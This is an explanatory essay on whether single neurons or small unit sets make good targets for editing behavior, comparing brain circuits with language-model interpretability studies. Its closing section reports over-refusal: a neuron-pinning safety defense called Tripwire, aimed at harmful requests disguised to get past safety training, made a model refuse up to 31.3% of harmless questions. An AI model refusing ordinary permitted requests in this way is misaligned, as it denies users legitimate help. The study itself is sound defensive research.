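In some circuits, one cell controls a behavior. Fish have a pair of large neurons in the hindbrain, the Mauthner cells, that trigger a rapid escape. A single spike in one of them contracts the muscles on the opposite side of the body, bending the fish into a C shape and turning it away from the threat. Flies have a similar pair, the giant fibers, which trigger a fast takeoff. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, activating a pair of command neurons called AVA makes the animal crawl backward, and destroying them badly impairs backward crawling.

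These cells are bottlenecks that collect signals from many sensory neurons and pass a command to many motor neurons, so changing one cell changes the whole movement. They are also called identified neurons, because researchers can find the same cell in every animal of the species, which no one can do for a particular neuron in the motor cortex or MT.

Mammals have bottlenecks too, usually close to the muscles. *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* compares two stages of the system that moves a rat's whiskers. In the facial nucleus, whose neurons connect directly to the muscles, each spike in one cell produces a brief twitch, usually of a single whisker, after a fixed delay. In the motor cortex, stimulating one cell affects movement over a longer time, and the direction and timing of the effect depend on the spikes around it.

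Even a bottleneck may be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary. A fish without Mauthner cells can still escape, usually after a longer delay, because other hindbrain neurons can start the movement. Flies without giant fibers can still take off, but more slowly. Silencing these cells removes the fastest version of the behavior and leaves slower ones, much as motion perception partly survived the loss of MT. We therefore can't infer from successfully activating a cell that deleting it would remove the behavior.

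If a later stage computes the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, changing neuron j's rate by Δ changes the sum by wⱼΔ. Selectivity describes how rⱼ depends on the world and does not directly measure wⱼ. The Mauthner cell is not very selective, since sudden sounds, touch and approaching objects can all activate it, yet one spike is enough to start an escape. Concept cells are far more selective, but each is probably one of millions that respond to the same person.

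## The argument against editing single units, premise by premise

A target's selectivity does not always predict its influence, so it has to be judged by what happens when someone edits it. Here, a target is coherent if editing it changes the intended behavior (effect), leaves other behavior nearly unchanged (specificity), and does both across contexts such as rephrased questions, new topics and other languages (stability).

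An edit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 hidden MLP units in a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random units barely changed it. On ten new questions, the drop was 24%. But replacing the units' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so the units probably supplied something used throughout the task rather than information about any one capital. The edit had a stable effect, but it would be a poor way to change a single fact, such as the capital of France.

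The case against single units has four steps:

1. Units carry several variables.
2. Changing a unit therefore changes all of them.
3. Each behavior draws on many units, so changing one has little effect.
4. Single units are therefore not coherent targets.

A small example shows how steps 2 and 3 can both be true, even though an edit too weak to affect the target might seem too weak to affect anything else.

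### A hundred units and two readouts

Suppose 100 units feed a target readout T and another readout O. Every unit has a weight of 0.1 in T. In O, units 1 to 50 have a weight of 0.1 and units 51 to 100 have a weight of −0.1. The two readouts are orthogonal because the products of their weights sum to 50 × 0.01 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.

To raise T by 1 through unit 1 alone, we have to change that unit by 10, which also raises O by 1. A smaller change shrinks both effects equally, so the side effect is always as large as the intended one. If the unit normally varies by about 1, silencing it will have little effect on either readout, and moving T by 1 will take the unit far outside its usual range.

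We can instead add 0.1 to every unit. T then rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, while the changes in O cancel. The length of this edit is only 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. No shorter edit can raise T by 1.

Two well-chosen units are also enough. Raising units 1 and 51 by 5 each adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to T and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to O.

| Units changed | Change in each | Length of edit | Change in T | Change in O |
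| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 51 | 5 | 7.1 | 1 | 0 |
| All 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The premises therefore count against editing a single unit, but they don't rule out editing a small set of units. The minimum size of the set depends on how many other readouts we want to protect.

### Why protecting M readouts generally takes M + 1 units

Suppose there are M other linear readouts, and we change k units by the amounts x₁ to xₖ. If tⱼ is the weight of unit j in the target readout and oᵢⱼ is its weight in the other readout i, the edit has to satisfy

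t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + tₖxₖ = 1

oᵢ₁x₁ + oᵢ₂x₂ + … + oᵢₖxₖ = 0, for every i from 1 to M

These are M + 1 equations in k unknowns. They generally have no solution with fewer than M + 1 units, and one solution with exactly M + 1. A population of 100 units can therefore protect up to 99 other readouts, but protecting all 99 requires using every unit.

The word "generally" is needed because there are two exceptions. If a unit contributes to the target and to none of the other readouts, editing that unit alone is enough, whatever M is. If the target is a weighted sum of the other readouts, no edit, including a direction edit, can change the target without changing at least one of them.

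A solution can also be useless in practice. Suppose two units have weights of 0.1 and 0.1 in T, and 0.1 and 0.09 in O. The only exact solution changes the first unit by −90 and the second by 100. Later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so their response to such extreme values is unlikely to match the equations.

The equations also require a separate amount of change for each unit. Gao and colleagues multiplied a whole set of hallucination neurons by the same factor, so they had only one number to choose. That number can set the size of the effect but can't, in general, also protect anything else. Ernst and colleagues found that a common factor works less well even for the target. When they shifted pairs of attention-head coordinates, the correct word got its highest score when the two strengths were unequal, and the best strength still varied widely after they adjusted for how much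 each coordinate normally changes.

A coherent target only has to leave other behavior nearly unchanged, which is easier. Suppose the other readouts give each unit a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 at random. If we raise k units by 10/k each, T still rises by 1, but each of the other readouts typically moves by about 1/√k. That is 0.5 for 4 units, 0.2 for 25 and 0.1 for all 100. The side effects shrink gradually as we spread the edit over more units, and we can do this without knowing what the other readouts are.

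### Do units carry several variables?

Neurons in most of the cortex have mixed selectivity, although concept cells come close to being exceptions. Units in language models range from fairly specialized to extremely mixed. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) grouped similar features together and counted how many groups each neuron was strongly connected to. Among neurons with any strong connections, more than a third connected to only one or two groups, but a few "super-neurons" connected to more than 500.

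Mixing is less of an obstacle if the variables are related. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with one or two other languages, and 57.6% formed a group shared with Japanese. These shared neurons are a bad target for changing only the model's Chinese, but they might be a reasonable one for changing how it handles the characters that Chinese and Japanese have in common, if those characters are why the neurons respond to both languages.

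Choosing units by their selectivity can also make an edit more specific. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in GPT-2 with 53 ambiguous words. They set units that respond to only one sense of a word to the average activation and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences using that sense and fell by 0.10 on sentences using the other. The same edit to an equal number of units that respond to both senses lowered perplexity by 0.07 on the first set of sentences and raised it by 0.17 on the second. By their measure, the edit to the selective units was 6.6 times as specific.

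Each of these edits changed a group of units, and the effects on the model's output were small. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating the selective units changed the output three to five times as much as ablating comparable units, but in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. Step 1 is therefore true of many units but not all, and the exceptions may be too weak to control much on their own.

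### Does changing a unit change everything it carries?

Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because a unit's selectivity does not determine which readouts use it. A unit might respond to both tone and context but feed only a readout of tone, so changing it would not affect judgments about context. Conversely, a purely selective unit can have broad effects if many later stages use it.

An edit therefore has to protect only the readouts that some later stage uses, and these may be far fewer than the variables an experimenter can decode. The toolbox *MINT* includes a measure for this purpose, intersection information, which estimates how much of the stimulus information in neural activity is also information about the animal's choice. A neuron's activity could identify a stimulus perfectly and still score zero. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish between features that are present in a language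 model's activations and features the model uses. A readout fitted by researchers can show that a feature is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention and a measured change in behavior.

The brain may use only a few readouts at any moment. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes the hypothesis that brain areas communicate through a few dimensions of their activity and don't share the rest. Tye and colleagues add that a brain cannot feasibly mix everything at once. Twenty binary variables have about a million combinations, but if one task needs ten of them and another needs the other ten, a brain that can switch between the two sets has only 2,048 combinations to handle. They suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals do some of this switching.

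This objection is strongest when a model has a narrow job. A company that uses a model only to sort support tickets can ignore an edit's side effects on other tasks. The objection is weaker for a general-purpose model, because a readout that plays no part in answering trivia questions may be essential for writing code. Such a model probably uses a very large number of readouts across all the text it handles.

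Another reply to step 2 is that an edit can depend on context. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that a polysemantic neuron tends to express each concept within a characteristic range of activation. Suppose a unit's activation is usually between 1 and 2 on French text and between 4 and 5 on chess notation. Zeroing the unit only between 4 and 5 would affect chess and mostly spare French. This method fails where the ranges overlap or both features are present. A readout of many units could detect chess more reliably, but then a population code would determine when the edit applies, and only the change itself would be confined to a single unit.

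The effect of editing a neuron also depends on whether it is masked or amplified. In *Signal in the Noise*, more polysemantic neurons generally had larger effects on the output, as step 2 would predict. But masking some of the super-neurons had less influence than masking less polysemantic neurons, while amplifying them often had far larger effects. A test that only zeroes units could therefore seriously underestimate the side effects of amplifying them.

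Finally, an edit affects the units downstream of its target. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, call these secondary effects and distinguish them from direct off-target effects, where the tool itself changes something it was not aimed at. An electrode, for example, can excite nerve fibers that pass near its tip. Software largely eliminates direct off-target effects because it can change one coordinate and nothing else, but secondary effects remain and can change behavior the edit was not meant to affect, even when the edited unit is purely selective.

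### Does each behavior draw on many units?

Jazayeri and Afraz give a geometric reason to expect weak effects. If behavior depends on a few dimensions of the activity of N units, a random push lies mostly outside those dimensions, and the part inside them shrinks as N grows. For a push of length 1 and a single readout direction, the typical component along the readout is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000.

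Changing one unit is no better than a random push if the readout weights all units about equally, as in the example above, but it is much better if one unit has most of the weight. Step 3 therefore holds only if the weights are spread fairly evenly, and it is false for bottlenecks such as the Mauthner cell. Language models may have similar bottlenecks in particular cases. In another experiment, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected units from one question into another and flipped the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. One unit was enough in 8 of those cases.

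A weak effect can also mislead researchers about what a unit does. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment on the mouse premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Silencing much of it in one hemisphere did not affect how well the preparatory activity distinguished between movements. Silencing it in both hemispheres severely disrupted this, even after the experimenters accounted for the larger volume of silenced tissue. The two hemispheres are tightly coupled, and either one apparently compensates when the other is silenced. The first result therefore doesn't show that the silenced area was irrelevant. But someone trying to change the behavior has the same problem whether the area is irrelevant or another area compensates for it.

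### Directions can fail too

People who accept the argument usually conclude that we should edit directions, and there is evidence that this can work when every unit is mixed. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) trained a network of 50 units to judge either the color or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The units responded to mixtures of the task variables and their connections looked complicated, but a circuit with only eight nodes captured 96% of the variance in their activity. Each node corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. The node for each context, color or motion, inhibits the nodes for the other feature.

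To test the circuit, Langdon and Engel changed its connections and worked out the matching edits to the full network. If qᵢ and qⱼ are the directions for nodes i and j, strengthening the connection from j to i corresponds to adding a multiple of the matrix qᵢqⱼᵀ to the network's connections. Activity along qⱼ then pushes the network further along qᵢ, while activity perpendicular to qⱼ has no additional effect. The changes in the network's choices matched the small circuit's predictions. Langdon and Engel also found that directions chosen only for their correlation with task variables tend not to affect behavior. Mixed units therefore don't rule out precise edits, but the choice of direction matters. This was also a very small network with a single task.

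*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for comparing methods that try to separate concepts that share neurons in language models. The method that did best in Llama 2 7B searches for a distributed representation that satisfies several causal requirements at once. These requirements are much like the equations for protecting M readouts.

Directions still interfere with each other if they overlap. Suppose we read each feature along its own direction, a vector of length 1. Pushing one feature by 1 then moves every other feature by the dot product of the two directions. If d features share m dimensions and d is larger than m, the squares of these unwanted movements add up to at least d/m − 1, averaged over which feature we push. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) studies 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304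 dimensions, so the average sum is at least 27. If that minimum were spread evenly, each of the other features would move by only about 0.02. This may be harmless when most features are absent and small disturbances have little effect on later layers, but features whose directions overlap strongly with the pushed one would move much more.

Miller and colleagues derived an upper limit on the resulting error in the model's output. The part due to the edit grows with the average squared overlap and with the square of the edit's size. They found that features do not become perpendicular on their own, so they added a penalty on overlap while fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder and then adapted the model to it. Accuracy on math problems did not drop significantly, and edits became more isolated. When they swapped the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in one word problem, the model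 solved the problem correctly but made Aquaman the main character.

### When the right direction depends on context

Overlap is a problem even if every feature has a fixed direction, but nonlinear mixing can also change a feature's direction. In the earlier example of tone and context, with three neurons a, b and ab, switching a from 0 to 1 changes their activity by (1, 0, 0) in the first context (b = 0) and by (1, 0, 1) in the second (b = 1). These two directions are 45 degrees apart.

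Now suppose we learn the vector (1, 0, 0) at b = 0 and add it at b = 1 to turn a on. The activity goes from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), a state that never occurs naturally. A readout that uses only the first neuron still gives the correct value. The XOR readout, a + b − 2ab, gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, although it should give 0 when a and b are both 1.

The learned vector happens to lie along one neuron here, so the direction edit is also a unit edit. The problem doesn't depend on this alignment, because we would get the same numbers if we rotated the population to spread the vector over all three neurons and adjusted the readouts to match.

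Researchers often average steering vectors over contexts to make them more general. Here the average of the two directions is (1, 0, ½), which makes the XOR readout wrong in both contexts. Adding it at b = 0 gives an XOR of 0 instead of 1, and adding it at b = 1 gives 1 instead of 0.

A correct edit has to add (1, 0, 0) in one context and (1, 0, 1) in the other. Both vectors lie in the same two-dimensional subspace, but the right one depends on *b*, so knowing the subspace isn't enough. It may be easier to edit *a* earlier in the network, before it combines with *b*, and let the network compute *ab* itself.

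Some evidence suggests that language models contain such interactions. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes experiments in which linear readouts recovered the XOR of two unrelated features from the activations of Llama 2 13B. In one case, the features were whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it contained "banana" or "shed". This XOR has no obvious use to a model. One commenter suggests that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, rather than computing the XOR separately. This is the same kind of context dependence as in the example. Another commenter tried a different pair of features in a different model and got at most 75% accuracy, which a readout can reach without any XOR signal.

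Activity seems to vary less along these XOR directions than along the directions for basic features, so the angle between contexts is probably much smaller than 45 degrees. If the third neuron computed 0.1ab, for example, the angle would be less than 6 degrees, and most readouts of a would transfer well between contexts. But a readout that used this small signal to compute XOR would have to multiply it by 20, and adding (1, 0, 0) at b = 1 would still make the readout's output 2. Whether the rotation matters again depends on whether anything later in the model uses the XOR.

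### Where the comparison with the brain holds and where it fails

The algebra of readouts applies equally to brains and models because later stages in both receive weighted sums of unit activity. The evidence about how mixed the units are, and how many of them contribute to the same function, transfers less well between the two.

Noise is one reason the brain needs redundancy. Tye and colleagues point out that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex have a low signal-to-noise ratio, although the population carries a lot of information. A brain therefore has to pool many neurons to get a reliable signal. A language model has no comparable noise, since the same prompt produces the same activations apart from rounding. Rounding is not always negligible, however. With 16-bit arithmetic, Yavuz found differences of up to 0.5 in the gap between the scores of two answers. Interference between features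 might give models a similar reason to pool units, but the brain's need for redundancy is not direct evidence for step 3 in a model.

Researchers also have far better access to models than to brains. Chris Olah points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that, unlike neuroscientists, he can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, read every weight and set any neuron to any value. In a model, we can calculate how much a hidden unit directly contributes to a given readout, whereas DeAngelis and Newsome had to infer a site's influence from a monkey's choices. We can also add any vector to its activations. The failure of single-neuron stimulation to control an animal therefore tells us little about editing a few units, each by its own calculated amount.

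Experiments on models are also exactly repeatable. Researchers can run the same prompt with and without an edit and attribute the whole difference to the edit, and other laboratories can study the same neuron in the same model. Brains change between trials and can recover from damage with practice, as the monkeys with MT lesions did. A model with fixed weights cannot relearn a behavior this way, although its later layers may immediately compensate for a missing component.

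The routes between brain areas are also less stable than those in a language model. *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* reports that the patterns through which visual areas influence each other can change within tens of milliseconds, so an intervention on a fixed direction might work at one moment and fail the next. A fixed direction is a more plausible target in a model because the weight matrices stay the same from token to token, but attention and nonlinear units still make its effect depend on the text.

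A model's weights also have a different origin. Tye and colleagues suggest that highly diverse mixing is useful when a population of neurons lacks information about which task it will have to support, perhaps because the neurons don't get detailed, individual error signals. Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, gives every weight such a signal, so a network can learn the few mixtures its task requires and no others. This would make units in a model less mixed than neurons in the prefrontal cortex. But language models have to predict nearly every kind of text, and superposition is a separate cause of mixing. Because these factors would increase mixing while backpropagation would reduce it, we can't use the cortical data to predict how mixed the units in a given layer will be.

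## Small sets of neurons as targets in language models

Researchers have to test a language model to find out how many units it needs for a behavior. In an early and influential test, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues looked for the units that BERT, an early language model, uses to recall facts. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word and scored how much each hidden MLP unit contributed to the right answer. Usually only a handful of units scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact. Suppressing these units lowered the probability of the right answer by about 30% on average, and amplifying them raised it by about as much.

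Dai and colleagues called them knowledge neurons, a name their evidence did not fully support. Niu and colleagues (2024, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*) used the same kind of search to find units for grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. They argued that the units store patterns of word use, which are not the same as knowledge of facts.

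As in the brain, how much a unit influences behavior is a separate question from how selective it is. Most experiments on small sets of units give much stronger evidence that the units can change a behavior than that each unit has a single meaning.

### Two hundred units for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues measured how many hidden MLP units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Each test sentence stops just before the verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should score "have" above "has". The measure m is the correct verb form's score minus the wrong one's.

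Every sentence had a partner whose subject was singular instead of plural, or vice versa. For each unit, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly m depends on that activation. They averaged this product over 300 pairs, kept the units with the highest averages, and tested the set on 40 new pairs.

They judged a set C by two scores. Let m(all) be the measure in the intact model and m(none) its value when every hidden MLP unit is fixed at its average activation. If only the units in C work normally, the measure is m(C), and if all units except those in C do, it is m(rest). Then

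faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

The ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 when all units are fixed. If m is 3.6 when only the chosen units work and 0.4 when only the others do, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

Both scores are necessary because a model may have redundant sets of units. If two separate sets could each produce the right verb form, keeping only one would give a faithfulness of 1, but removing it would change nothing, so completeness would also be 1. Deleting that set would not remove the behavior, even though the set is sufficient for it.

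About 200 units, less than 0.05% of the 458,752 hidden MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B, brought both scores close to their ideal values, averaged over four kinds of sentence. The number of distinct units may be smaller, because Arora and colleagues count a unit again at each position in the sentence where it matters. The sets were about as small as sets of sparse autoencoder features. The roughly 100-fold advantage of hidden units over MLP outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 2B.

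The size of the set depends partly on the search method. RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it estimates each unit's influence, reduced the set to 200 units. Integrated gradients, a standard way of estimating influence, needed more units to reach the same scores. A large set can therefore result from a poor search and does not prove that the behavior is widely distributed.

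The two hundred units are also only part of the mechanism, because the attention heads kept working normally throughout and the units depend on one another. When the researchers instead started from the 1,000 most important units and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

### What the units respond to

Some of the 500 most important units for sentences like the one about the secretaries look like grammar detectors. One in layer 17 has its highest activations on plural nouns in several languages. Others respond to things that have little to do with each other:

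| Layer | Strong positive activations | Strong negative activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to" | Plural subjects in English |
| 30 | The end of English phrases that join two names with "and" | Plural nouns and verbs in other languages |
| 25 | The word "Times" | Words that introduce a list or an example |

A unit in a gated MLP layer can have two such profiles because its activation can be positive or negative, and the layer adds or subtracts the unit's output vector accordingly. Zeroing the unit in layer 19 would remove its contribution in both cases, so an edit meant for English subjects might also affect Portuguese verbs.

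A language model wrote many of these descriptions, which are based on the texts that activate each unit most strongly. Such texts can seem coherent even for random directions, and they don't show what the unit does at moderate activations. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the units are mixed than that any one of them, such as the unit labelled "plural nouns", is pure.

### From Dallas to Austin

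Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. An automatic search found 257 units that contributed substantially to the answer. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for the idea of a capital and one for outputting "Austin".

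They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups could change the model's top answer, usually in the way their labels suggested. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

The labels fit the groups better than they fit some of the individual units. One of the three units in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. The researchers chose the 23 units because the units' descriptions made sense, so they provide little evidence about how interpretable the other 234 are.

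One unit in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. Its description is the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. For most questions, they could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital, for example "Texas" instead of "Austin".

This is good evidence that a single hidden unit can control the answers to questions about different states. It is weaker evidence that the unit would be a good target, because the researchers tracked only the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in questions with nearly the same wording. A developer would also need to know how the edit affects the model's response to a question about the capital of France, or to text unrelated to capitals.

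Before examining any of these groups, Arora and colleagues removed by hand 12 units that appeared in every circuit they traced, at many positions, and seemed to be always active. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read, but a model may well need such units to produce the behavior. An automatic search for targets would also keep finding them, as Yavuz's search for capital-city units probably did.

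### Small sets of attention-head coordinates

Ernst and colleagues switch on tasks by shifting a few coordinates of attention-head outputs, rather than hidden MLP units. For each coordinate, they compute the average difference in activation between prompts that contain ten worked examples of a task and prompts that contain none. They estimate how much shifting each coordinate by that difference would raise the score of the right answer, and choose the n most promising coordinates. An optimization procedure then repeatedly changes which coordinates to shift and how far, without ever using more than n.

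The repeated adjustment is necessary because edits interact. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x into two units and multiplies them, so the output is x². When x is 1, adding 1 before the copying step makes both units 2 and raises the output from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Adding 1 to only one of the two units raises the output to 2, a gain of 1. With both edits, the units become 3 and 2 and the output becomes 6, a gain of 5, whereas the separate gains add up to 4. Attention multiplies activations in a similar way, so the coordinates that work best individually do not necessarily form the best set.

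With 64 coordinates, the refined sets reached average accuracies of 86% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of task. Sets taken directly from the initial ranking, all scaled by one common factor, reached 53% to 74%. Using 2,560 to 4,096 coordinates instead of 64 raised the refined method's accuracy by at most three percentage points. Sets of fewer than 64 coordinates worked much better when spread across layers than when kept in one layer.

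A widely used steering vector for such tasks reached only 33% to 63% at the best layer for each task. The researchers fitted the coordinates to produce the right answers but computed the steering vector by averaging the outputs of attention heads, so the result does not show that a few coordinates are better than a direction. A fairer comparison would optimize both the coordinates and the vector.

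These experiments also test only whether edits can turn a behavior on. The models could already do most of the tasks when given examples, and the edits let them do so without examples. Someone who wants to remove a behavior also needs to know whether the model can still produce it without using the same coordinates.

In a second experiment, Ernst and colleagues used sets of 256 coordinates to make Gemma 2 9B include particular concepts in its answers, from informal speech to science. Across 150 concepts for which this worked well, 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so each set contained at least 65 of them on average. These coordinates evidently help the model express almost any concept, so finding one in the set for informal speech does not mean that it represents informal speech.

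The rest of each set was more specific. The researchers grouped concepts by how many coordinates their sets shared, and most groups contained related concepts. The combination of coordinates seems to encode the meaning, as in a population code.

### Units that prefer a language

LAPE, a common method for finding language-specific units, records how often each unit is active on text in each language and selects units that are active mainly for one or a few languages.

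Units that respond most to a language may not be necessary for the model's performance in that language. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) zeroed sets of MLP units in Llama 2 7B and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They compared the units selected by LAPE with those selected by their own method, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the model's output. Their method selects units whose contributions in the target language are small on most inputs and very large on a few.

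| Units zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese units (LAPE) | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese units (CRANE) | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Chinese units (CRANE) | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| As many random units as in the Chinese set | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Zeroing LAPE's Vietnamese units did not lower the Vietnamese score. The Vietnamese units that Le and Li chose were clearly necessary for Vietnamese, since the model did no better without them than guessing among four options. But zeroing them also removed half of the model's English accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, and two thirds of its Chinese accuracy above that level. Zeroing their Chinese units lowered the Chinese score less than zeroing random units did.

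Further training can make the same set of units more specific. When the researchers zeroed the Vietnamese units in the chat version of the model, without searching for new ones, the Vietnamese score fell from 40.7% to 28.7%. The English score fell by only 2.9 percentage points and the Chinese score by 2.2.

LAPE's failure may be partly due to how it measures preference. It counts a unit as active whenever its activation is positive, so it can miss a unit that is always positive but much stronger in one language, or one that is negative only in English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* instead compares the full range of activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activations of LAPE's English units with their averages in other languages did no measurable damage. The same edit to the English units found by the new method raised the model's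 average loss on English text by 1.47, which means the probability of the correct next token fell to about a quarter of its previous value, on a geometric average.

Even the new method found no useful set of units specific to Chinese, and editing the ones it found raised the loss by only 0.01. But editing 232 units shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese text and 0.92 on Japanese text. A small set can therefore be a good target for two languages together even when there is no good target for one of them alone.

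Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found much cleaner separation by zeroing more units. They measured each unit's average absolute activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, then computed each domain's share of the unit's total. A unit with no preference would have a 25% share for each domain. For each domain, they zeroed the 2% of hidden MLP units with the highest shares and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random units.

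In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, zeroing a domain's units raised the loss on that domain by 1.8 to 3.4 on average and left the average loss on the other domains almost unchanged. In Mistral 7B, zeroing the Chinese units raised the loss by 8.58 on Chinese and by 0.01 on English.

The choice of test might explain part of the contrast with CRANE. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text in a language, while a multiple-choice question can often be answered with a single letter. The Spanish and Chinese units were concentrated in the last layers, where the model forms its final prediction of the next word. Without the Chinese units, a model might be unable to write Chinese but still process a Chinese question well enough to choose the right letter.

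A wider range of tests can also uncover side effects that the first test missed. Zeroing the code units made all three models worse at math problems written in English, although the units had seemed to be a specific target because zeroing them barely changed the loss on English. Llama 3.2 3B solved only 5.3% of the problems with the code units zeroed, compared with 29.3% with random units zeroed and 37.3% when intact. The other two models scored 16 and 17 percentage points lower with the code units zeroed than with random units zeroed.

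The same procedure failed for academic subjects. Armstrong and colleagues sorted exam questions into quantitative, biomedical, humanities and elementary science subjects. None of the 939,008 units across the three models had a share above 60% for any subject, although about 1% did for a language or for code. Zeroing the units most selective for a subject did little damage specific to that subject. Yet a linear readout identified the subject of a question more than 85% of the time.

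They think units specialize when parts of the training text use different tokens, as Chinese and English do. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on one changes many of the weights that the other uses. Requests that a model should refuse also look much like requests it should answer. If this explanation is right, we should expect few units to serve only safety.

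### Safety neurons

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found evidence of both concentration and overlap. They looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between a model with safety training and the same model without it. They then copied these neurons' activations from the first model into the second while it ran. Doing this for about 5% of the model's neurons restored about 90% of the safety behavior.

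In a model the size of Mistral 7B, 5% of the hidden units is about 23,000 neurons. Many of these neurons were also among the most important for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness required different activations from them. Deleting or amplifying the shared neurons would be a poor way to improve one behavior without affecting the other. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by copying each neuron's activation at every step from a model that already behaved safely.

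Several defenses from 2026 use smaller sets of neurons. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that makes a model refuse harmful requests that an attacker has disguised to get past its safety training. The paper defines a neuron as either of the two numbers that a gated MLP layer combines to produce each hidden activation, so every hidden unit counts as two neurons.

The researchers recorded every neuron's activation at the end of 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless ones and 200 exam questions. They kept neurons that were reliably more active on harmful requests and then applied a filter for specificity. If μₕ, μₛ and μᵤ are a neuron's average activations on harmful requests, harmless requests and exam questions, the filter computes

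ρ = (μᵤ − μₛ) / (μₕ − μₛ)

A ρ near 0 means the neuron responds to exam questions as it does to other harmless text, and a ρ near 1 means it responds to them as strongly as to harmful requests. The researchers discarded neurons with ρ above 0.5 and, of the rest, took the 1,000 or 2,500 that best separated harmful from harmless requests.

The defense holds these neurons at their average activations for harmful requests, which makes the model more likely to refuse. It can do so permanently, through an equivalent change to the weights, or only when a separate detector flags a prompt. The results for Llama 3.1 8B depend heavily on this choice.

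| Defense | Successful attacks | Answer quality | Harmless questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0% |
| 2,500 neurons, flagged prompts only | 0.5% | 6.48 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 neurons, always on | 1.1% | 5.10 | 8.8% |
| 2,500 neurons, always on | 0.3% | 4.84 | 31.3% |

Another language model scored the quality of answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10. Quality fell only slightly when the edit was limited to flagged prompts, because the detector leaves most harmless prompts unedited. The small loss is therefore not evidence that the neurons are specific to safety. Keeping the edit always on is a better test of specificity, and it lowered quality considerably.

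Refusals alone cannot explain the whole drop in score with 1,000 neurons. If each refusal scored 1 and the other answers stayed as good as before, refusing 8.8% of questions would lower the average from 6.60 to about 6.1. The actual score was 5.10, so the edit probably made many of the remaining answers worse too. With 2,500 neurons, refusals would be enough to explain the drop.

Other parts of the model must also help determine whether it treats a request as harmful. With the 2,500 neurons fixed at their "harmful" values, the model still answered more than two thirds of the harmless questions. If those neurons alone determined the outcome, it would have refused every request.

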